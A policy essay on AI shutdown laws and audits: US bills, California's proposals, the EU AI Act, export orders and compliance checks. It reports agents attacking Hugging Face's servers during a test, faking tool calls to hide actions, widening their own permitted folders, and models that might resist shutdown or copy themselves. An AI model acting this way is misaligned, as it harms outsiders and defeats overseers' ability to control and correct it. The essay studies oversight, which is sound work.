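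The competition argument is also much weaker when a company's own agents are attacking outsiders. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's competitive position, and a rival's carelessness would not have made the break-in acceptable. A developer can reasonably ask others to join it before it stops developing more capable models for a long period, but competition does not justify continuing a run it cannot contain.

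OpenAI now argues that voluntary rules are not enough. Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also called for compatible international standards, since an American law would leave foreign developers free to continue. Under a common rule, companies would not have to choose between safety and keeping up with competitors. The rule would also require lawmakers to decide who may order a stop and on what evidence.

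## When a government may order a shutdown

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no law that gives officials a power designed for shutting down AI systems. Bills in Congress would create such a power, and California's government has recommended one for the state. The European Union can restrict general-purpose models, but its procedure is not designed for emergencies. When the US government wanted to cut off access to two models in June, it used an export law.

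Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is still dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Shutdown proposals differ widely on these questions.

### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. Lieu's office published a draft dated 13 July. The campaign site 5 Calls, in *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 9917 and says it would require testing before deployment. The draft contains no such requirement, so either the sponsors added one before introducing the bill or the campaign is mistaken.

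The bill is not known to have passed. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act on AI before the November elections.

The draft applies to a "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices, as determined by the secretary of homeland security. The amount of computing needed to reach the threshold therefore changes with market prices. A system developed with 60 million chip-hours would be covered at $2 a chip-hour, for a total of $120 million, but not at $1, for a total of $60 million. The draft does not specify which date's price applies.

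A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that contains one.
- It makes the technology available to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill doesn't make clear whether "the technology" means one particular model or everything the company has built above the cost threshold. If it means one model, the law would not cover a new flagship right away. A model released in September 2026 could not be covered before January 2027, and then only if it had earned $500 million in four months. If it means all of them, OpenAI would qualify through the models it already sells, and its duties would extend to unreleased models above the threshold. This wider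 reading fits the bill's purpose better, and the definition of a covered technology doesn't require a release. But a court could prefer the narrower reading, because the conditions refer to offering "such technology" to others.

A developer that only publishes its weights also might not be covered by the law, because a download page may not be "similar" to a hosted service and the developer may earn little from a model it gives away. The secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so these rules would largely determine whom the law covers.

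### What companies would have to be able to do

The secretary would write a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary considers risky
- shut the technology down

The draft does not mention training. "Shut down" might cover a training run, but a developer could argue that it covers only a system in use. This matters because some of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were running in training or tests.

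Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the law would also require the ability to throttle a model and include a graduated response. The draft is weaker, because the secretary only has to consider requiring graduated measures when writing the rule. These measures would apply when there is credible evidence of a risk, and would match how severe and immediate it is. They include slowing the model or limiting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

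### The four kinds of covered incident

The secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The table lists the four kinds of covered incident and compares them with the attack on Hugging Face, leaving aside for now an exclusion for testing.

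| Covered incident | Did the Hugging Face attack involve it? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one | No known case |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | No reported deaths, and the known damage to customers was small |
| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Possibly, since some agents faked tool calls |
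| A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Probably |

The loss-of-control category is the widest because it has no minimum level of harm. One of its examples is a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission. Hossain and Mahmud saw an agent do something similar when it added a folder to its own list of permitted locations. If that agent ran on a covered model, a harmless change to one user's settings could count as a covered incident. The definition would not rule out a shutdown in response, but the requirement that the secretary respond proportionately should.

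The same category may be too narrow in another way, because it depends on the system's goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that in the Hugging Face case a system "was directed to do something, and then did it", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). OpenAI did want its agents to solve the hacking tasks, so a company could argue that its agents had pursued the intended goal by forbidden means. The draft's examples suggest that forbidden means should count too, but a court would have to decide.

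### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

The bill's emergency power would probably not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents, although Lieu's office cites that attack as a reason for the bill. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power.

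However, the draft defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The attack took place outside the test if "outside" refers to where the harm happens, but it was part of the test if "outside" refers to what the developer was doing at the time. The draft does not define "structured testing", and a company facing an order would naturally choose the reading that exempts it.

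The attack also involved a commercial model and an internal research model, and the draft covers the internal one only on the wider reading of "the technology". The draft might therefore not cover an unreleased model under evaluation, either because nobody outside the company can buy it or because it is being tested.

The secretary could not fix this by rule, because the power to update definitions covers only those of the company and the technology. Congress would have to change the exclusion, and could limit it to conduct that stays inside the controlled environment. Developers could then provoke bad behaviour in a test without triggering the law, but an attack on someone else's computers would count even if it began in a test.

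Lieu's office also cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The concern was what people might do with the models' hacking ability. The draft does not count a dangerous ability as an incident, so the secretary could not have ordered those models offline either unless an incident had already occurred.

### The order and the appeal

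A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify that the company had done so.

Suppose the secretary orders a model offline at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the company asks right at that deadline, the secretary has until noon the following Monday to decide. No answer by then counts as a refusal. The model could therefore be offline for a week while the only person reviewing the order is the official who gave it.

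The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The draft does not require the company to wait for the secretary's answer first. American courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it. The draft does not remove that power, but it sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal is sensible, because suspending it would let a dangerous system run for days. The draft's weakness is that the order has no expiry date and the secretary has no duty to lift it once the danger has passed. Even if the original reason for the order had gone, a company might win only by persuading a court that the order was unlawful from the start.

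### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which stopped the quick passage but did not defeat the bill. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

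Kennedy's approach avoids most worries about government power. It would help if a company wanted to stop a model but had never built the means to do so. A government order would matter most if a company had the means and refused to use them, and Kennedy's approach would not help in that case.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in the House in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This goes further than Lieu's bill because the power would cover models still in development and the secretary would not have to wait for an incident.

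### From SB 1047 to California's new proposal

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in 2024. The act would have required developers to have the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. This timing is a strength because it prevents a developer from discovering halfway through a training run that it has no way to stop.

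Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Critics had feared that it would stifle innovation and harm developers who publish their models.

SB 53, the successor to California's SB 1047, became law in 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Analysts at the California State Assembly called it much narrower than SB 1047 and noted that an amended version required developers to disclose information about their ability to shut down a model but did not require them to have that ability.

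On 18 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch, among other measures. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a change in position since the veto. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The report's recommendations are not binding, and the state cannot order a shutdown under them unless the legislature turns them into law. Legislators could propose bills when they returned on 7 December.

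UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* sets out the conditions for an order:

- **Evidence.** Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control.
- **Effect.** The order would apply at once and continue during court review. The developer could ask a court to suspend it.
- **Severity.** Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.
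- **End.** They would have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

The developer would have the first duty to contain a problem. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could use its power if a company refused to act. Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, reports that the state could also do so if a company was unable to act, and that it would treat a complete shutdown as a last resort. Companies would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare containment plans for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

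These plans address two gaps in Lieu's draft by covering training and involving the companies that own the computers. They would not reach every copy of a model. According to Al Bayan, the report accepts that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable.

### Limits on AI that designs its successors

The report also recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could restrict that work if it posed a catastrophic risk.

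A cap differs from a shutdown order because it may apply to a system that is doing exactly what its developer wants. The worry is that each model could help build a more capable one faster than people can check it. A cap could slow this process before anyone had evidence of misconduct.

The phrase "without human input" would be a poor basis for such a cap, because a developer could avoid the cap by having an employee approve each step by reflex. Computing power is easier to measure. A state could, for example, limit automated research to 10% of a developer's chips. But the same agents may write research code and repair billing systems, so someone would still have to decide which work counts as research. The published summaries give no figure for the cap.

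The table compares the main American proposals. None of them is in force.

| Proposal | Who gives the order | What has to be true first | What the order could restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July draft | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident has occurred | Inference, users' access or the whole system |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of commerce | A company's actions present an imminent catastrophic risk | The company's AI development |
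| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company decides | The company's own model |
| California report | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control | Models, agents, access and training |

### The export order of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country.

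Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order lasted 18 days. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, Tom's Hardware reports.

Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He also argues that the United States has great power over frontier AI without a coherent standard for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). An export law governs who may receive a technology, but it provides no test for whether a model has escaped its operator's control or whether a milder measure would be enough.

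The order shows that a government can get a hosted model offline quickly if the company cooperates. It might not have stopped an agent that a developer ran internally, like the one in the Medicare case.

British users, who had no say in the matter, also lost access without warning (Mondaq, *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*). Britain has similar powers under its Export Control Act 2002, but these mainly concern technology leaving the country and would not directly stop its use inside Britain. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government has rejected calls for its own kill switch.

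### What the EU can already do

The European Union's AI Act contains a stop requirement and a separate power to restrict models. The stop requirement, in Article 14, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that help run critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 14 does not give this control to a public authority.

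The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. The invoice agent would probably not be high-risk on either date.

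Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with such a request. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

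The Commission's power is broad but may be slow to use. The Commission can start by requesting documents and evaluating the model, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. This process suits a model whose safeguards are persistently weak, but is poorly suited to an attack that lasts a weekend. Article 93 also refers to making a model available on the market, so it is debatable whether the Commission could use it against a model that a developer runs only internally.

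### Asking a court

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A government can ask for one without any AI law if it has another legal claim, such as that a company's agents have broken into computers. In American federal courts, a judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers how likely the claim is to succeed, whether serious harm would otherwise follow, how the order would affect both sides, and the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, occasionally without hearing the other side.

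If the government goes to court, a judge who is independent of both the company and the government of the day decides. But the government needs enough evidence to persuade the judge, who may know little about AI, and it needs to know whom to sue. Courts have also mostly dealt with harm after it has happened. The attacks by OpenAI's agents were already over when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November 2026 to hold the company legally responsible, CalMatters reports.

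### How much evidence should an order need?

A government that orders a shutdown has to specify the point at which the danger justifies it. Experts cited in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* doubt that this is easy. Someone would have to recognise in real time that a model had passed that point, have the legal authority to act, and document the decision.

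How much evidence a government should require also depends on what the measure would cost. Suppose a harm would cost $10 billion, and withdrawing a model from all its customers would prevent it but cost $200 million. On these invented figures, withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of the harm is above 2%, because 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. If suspending one customer's account would prevent the same harm for $20,000, suspension is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 500,000.

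A single standard for every measure will therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others. California's "compelling evidence" standard is reasonable for a complete shutdown, but it could prevent officials from briefly suspending one account on a well-founded suspicion. The July draft is more restrictive because it requires an incident to have occurred, so even a 90% chance of a disaster tomorrow would not qualify. Its definition of loss of control partly makes up for this, because it could cover early misconduct that has not yet hurt anyone.

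A better rule would let officials order a short, narrow restriction on modest evidence and require much stronger evidence to extend or widen it. Stock exchanges already set a lower threshold for a short halt than for closing the market for the day. Officials' estimates of the risk would be rough, and officials under pressure might inflate them, so a court would need to review the reasoning soon afterwards.

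### Political misuse

A government could use the power to shut down an AI company's main product for reasons unrelated to safety. A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gives some basis for this worry. Their contract restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human intervention. When Anthropic would not give up those restrictions, the department named Claude a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using it, though the extent of the ban was still unclear. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, describes the dispute in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, an interview by Mounk. Mounk observes that the government usually reserves this label for companies such as Huawei, which he describes as effectively controlled by the Chinese state.

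During the dispute over contract terms, officials used a security measure against an AI company. This does not show that they would abuse a shutdown order, which would be a different power with different conditions. An official might not need to issue an order, since the threat of one could change how a company behaves.

Leicht, in *Locked Down*, takes the security risks seriously and expects governments to take more control of AI, but warns against leaving that control to "capricious political appointees". He wants solutions that distribute power as well as concentrate it. The July draft is weak by that standard. A political appointee decides whether an incident has occurred, chooses the measure and rules on the first appeal. The secretary has to consult two other officials, but they serve the same president. The secretary's mandatory report to Congress is a better check, though it comes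 only after an order.

California's proposal offers more protection because officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure and withdraw the order when the danger passed. Neither proposal requires a judge to renew an order for it to stay in force. If every order expired after, say, 72 hours unless a judge approved it, officials could still act at once but could not keep a rival's or a critic's product offline for weeks on their own authority.

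### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown also stops every harmless service that runs on the model. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about companies that rely on a model the government orders offline.

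Much of this harm comes from shutting down more than necessary, so being able to suspend a single account, as the July draft requires, also protects every other customer. When the fault is in the model itself, moving customers to an earlier version may keep their services running. Last year's model would probably work well enough for the invoice agent, but it might not for a security firm that relies on the newest model's capabilities.

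A fallback also has to exist before the order arrives. The draft only calls for the secretary to consider requiring one, and it gives a company 48 hours to object but no guaranteed time to prepare its customers. A regulator could require developers to keep the previous version ready and to move some customers onto it as a drill. This would be expensive for a large model, but the cost would fall on the companies that earn the most from other people's dependence on the model.

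### Would an order arrive in time?

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face case supports his view, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. Before then, no official could have known which company to send an order to. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that a capable model might resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere first.

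Supporters can accept most of this and still want the law. An order would matter when an incident lasts longer than a weekend, or when a company knows about a danger but prefers to keep its product running. Requiring companies to maintain a working shutdown mechanism could help even if no official ever gave an order, because companies could use it themselves when they needed to. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports Lieu's bill, says no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut a system down.

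In *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), Lieu replies to critics that OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four services. He argues that a person who did the same would have committed a felony. This is a good argument for holding someone responsible for such attacks, but a weaker one for his bill, which would probably treat this attack as part of a test.

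Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. That can happen with any minimum standard, and a company that satisfied the July draft could still have a stop that fails in practice, since the draft does not explicitly require regular drills. But the developers' record in 2026 gives little reason to think competition was already producing better stops. OpenAI announced Control Room, its fast stop for research jobs, only after its agents had broken into other companies.

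Reason compares the bill with the years of approvals and paperwork that, in its view, held back commercial drones in the United States. The comparison is weak because drone makers had to wait for permission before flying, whereas the July draft would let a developer release a model without permission, as long as the developer could turn the model off.

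## How compliance is checked and breaches are punished

If a law requires developers to be able to turn their models off, someone has to define what counts as a working stop, check that each company has one, and penalise those that do not. California has laws on AI auditors and incident reports, but its plan to make developers demonstrate a shutdown is still a recommendation.

### Who would write the technical standard

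In the United States, the body most likely to write such a standard is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards but does not enforce them. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) already recommends that organisations have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that do not perform as intended, and that they make someone responsible for doing so. The framework sets no time limit, test or failure rate, so a company that can stop an agent in 35 seconds and one that has only a phone number to call could both claim to follow it.

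NIST has since begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, NIST warns that without reliable agents that can work with each other, "innovators may face a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". This argument is mainly about making agents useful, but common formats for identity and permissions would also help with stopping them. For example, if a company revokes its purchasing agent's authority, a freight firm's software must be able to read the revocation to act on it.

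The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September 2026, would direct NIST to write standards for controlling agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), these would advise organisations on how to:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems
- verify who built and operates each one
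- monitor agents as they run, including for behaviour outside their approved limits
- revoke an agent's access at any time

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be guidance for everyone else, so the company with the invoice agent would have to follow them only if it sold to the government. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

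The inventory would be hardest to keep for the most dangerous agents. Infoblox, which supports the bill and sells products for managing the domain name system, wants the standards for discovering agents to be built on that system. Such a register would list only agents that their operators enter. It would not have listed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which Hugging Face detected by monitoring its own systems.

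Other bills would also produce voluntary standards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes one that would authorise NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidance and help run test facilities. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the secretary of homeland security 180 days from enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. The secretary's binding rule on shutdown capability would be due after 90 days, so companies might have to comply for three months before they saw any advice on how to do so.

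The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act, including one on human oversight, which the Act's "stop button" article covers. Once the European Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The drafts are late, which was one reason the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

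In 2024, the international bodies ISO and IEC published TS 8200, a technical specification on how an operator can observe an automated AI system's state and take control of the system. Another of their standards, ISO/IEC 42001, lets an outside body certify a company's procedures for managing AI. A certificate is evidence that the company has procedures, but not that a particular agent will stop. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a maximum time or failure rate for stopping an agent.

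### Documents and incident reports

The easiest check is to read what a company has written, such as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that break this law. A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, though a company can make compliance easy by promising little. The framework also can't show that a control works, as PocketOS discovered when a token it thought was limited was used to delete its database.

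Incident reports give officials evidence of which limits failed. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent threat, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours (California State Assembly, 2025). The November recommendations would shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines by severity, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

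A shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July 2026 and publicly named its models the next day, before either a 48-hour deadline (22 July) or a 15-day deadline (4 August) would have passed. Shorter deadlines help most when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet. They do not speed up discovery. The Hugging Face attack was discovered nine days after it started, and Anthropic did not find its models' break-ins, which began in April, until July.

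The definition of a reportable incident probably matters more. SB 53 counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and might not have qualified. California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that many incidents go unreported. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, though some of these incidents may have been trivial. The November report recommends expanding what companies must report.

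The public may not see the reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt from disclosure nonpublic information that companies submit to the secretary. Secrecy is reasonable for details of an unrepaired flaw, but the public then can't easily tell whether officials acted on a warning. Employees are another source of information, and the California panel wants to extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former staff.

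### Audits, embedded evaluators and drills

An outside auditor can test a company's claims instead of just reading them, as METR and Redwood Research did when they found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. But an audit describes a system as it was during the audit, and a new model or a mistake in the network settings can make the findings outdated within a day.

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a company continuously. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept them. They could see unreleased models, training runs and alerts as they happened, which is valuable because many of the incidents of 2026 were internal. An evaluator who had seen the alert of 27 June could have asked why OpenAI was letting the run continue.

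Access alone would not have let the evaluator stop the run. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, but supervisors do not always make banks fix the problems they find. In its April 2023 review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. AI evaluators would need a way to take an ignored warning to somebody with the power to act, and they would need to stay independent of the colleagues they saw every day.

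A live drill is the most direct way to test a stop. A verifier could choose a running agent without warning, order the company to stop it, and measure the time from the order to the agent's last action, using records the company can't edit. Such a drill could check OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room.

One success would prove little. Suppose that a verifier picks 20 jobs at random and all of them stop on time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

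(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails to stop about 14% of the time has a 5% chance of stopping successfully in all 20 trials. Twenty successes would therefore let a verifier rule out failure rates above 14% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 10%. To rule out rates above 1%, the verifier would need 299 successful stops in a row. Running that many trials is feasible for stopping single jobs, but nobody will withdraw a model from all its customers 299 times.

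A drill also can't show that the stop would work against an agent that resists, unless the drill includes such an agent. And it doesn't test whether staff would order the stop in a real emergency. OpenAI's on-call staff did not do so in June.

### What the audit laws require

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. Governor Newsom announced in November that he had told state agencies to fast-track both.

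A California State Assembly analysis of SB 813, written before the bill was signed, describes a new commission that would write minimum and advanced standards. The minimum standards would cover whether a system meets California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards whether it goes substantially further. The commission would also set criteria for designating auditors as verification organisations, and procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration.

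These laws regulate auditors but do not appear to require developers to hire one, since the governor's office presents mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal. Any gaps in the law would also be gaps in the minimum standards. If California does not require a working shutdown, an auditor could find that a developer meets the minimum without asking the developer to stop a model.

Illinois has its own audit measure, SB 315. A developer that operates nationally could therefore face auditors who apply different standards in different states.

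The California recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

The timetable has already slipped. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom announced in late November that his administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted lawmakers to pass before he left office. That would have required a special session. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), published on 2 December, the legislative expert Chris Micheli thought a special session unlikely and expected the new legislature to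 take up the legislation in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

Congress could also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks in September on a bill that would do this. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks Congress is now unlikely to pass such a bill and a court challenge is the bigger danger. He is campaigning for the plan, but his view fits the fact that Congress has passed little else on AI.

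A bill under discussion in the Senate would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". According to WLRN, the Frontier Act, in the House, would instead create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent assessors, and a company's audit duties would depend on its revenue and resources. Neither bill appears to have become law.

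### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. Even an auditor that takes no fee can feel this pressure, because it depends on the company for access to its models and records.

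The November report suggests having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire their own. There is good evidence for this idea from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

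The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Checking AI companies is also harder than measuring emissions from a chimney. A second inspector can measure the same chimney a week later, but a second evaluator may need weeks of access to a model that the company has since changed. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so even random assignment might keep sending the same two or three evaluators to the same companies. Central payment and repeat checks would still be worth copying. The California report, as CalMatters describes it, proposes only a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, which would fund a public computing programme.

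Licensing gives auditors a reason to be strict, because they could lose their business over a lenient audit. This works only if someone discovers that the audit was lenient, which again requires repeat checks. Government auditors, as in the Senate proposal, would not need to please the companies, but politicians could pressure them, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

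### What a breach of the White House Accord would cost

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, September 2026).

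A company that broke the accord would therefore face no fine under it, and no official could use the accord to make the company replace a weak auditor. The breach might embarrass the company or annoy the White House, which can put pressure on the industry through its AI purchases and in other ways.

General consumer law might apply in some cases, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. If a company announced that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive. A promise to maintain "robust" controls would be much harder to prove false. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

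### How large the penalties are

The table compares the maximum penalties.

| Rule | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July draft | Proposed | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions, such as disobeying a shutdown order |
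| Frontier Act | Proposed | Civil or criminal penalties |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None |

The daily penalty ceilings in the U.S. House of Representatives draft are small relative to the revenue of the companies they would cover. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, so its figure is uncertain. At that rate, OpenAI would take in about $192 million a day. A $20 million penalty would be about a tenth of one day's revenue, and a $2 million penalty about a hundredth.

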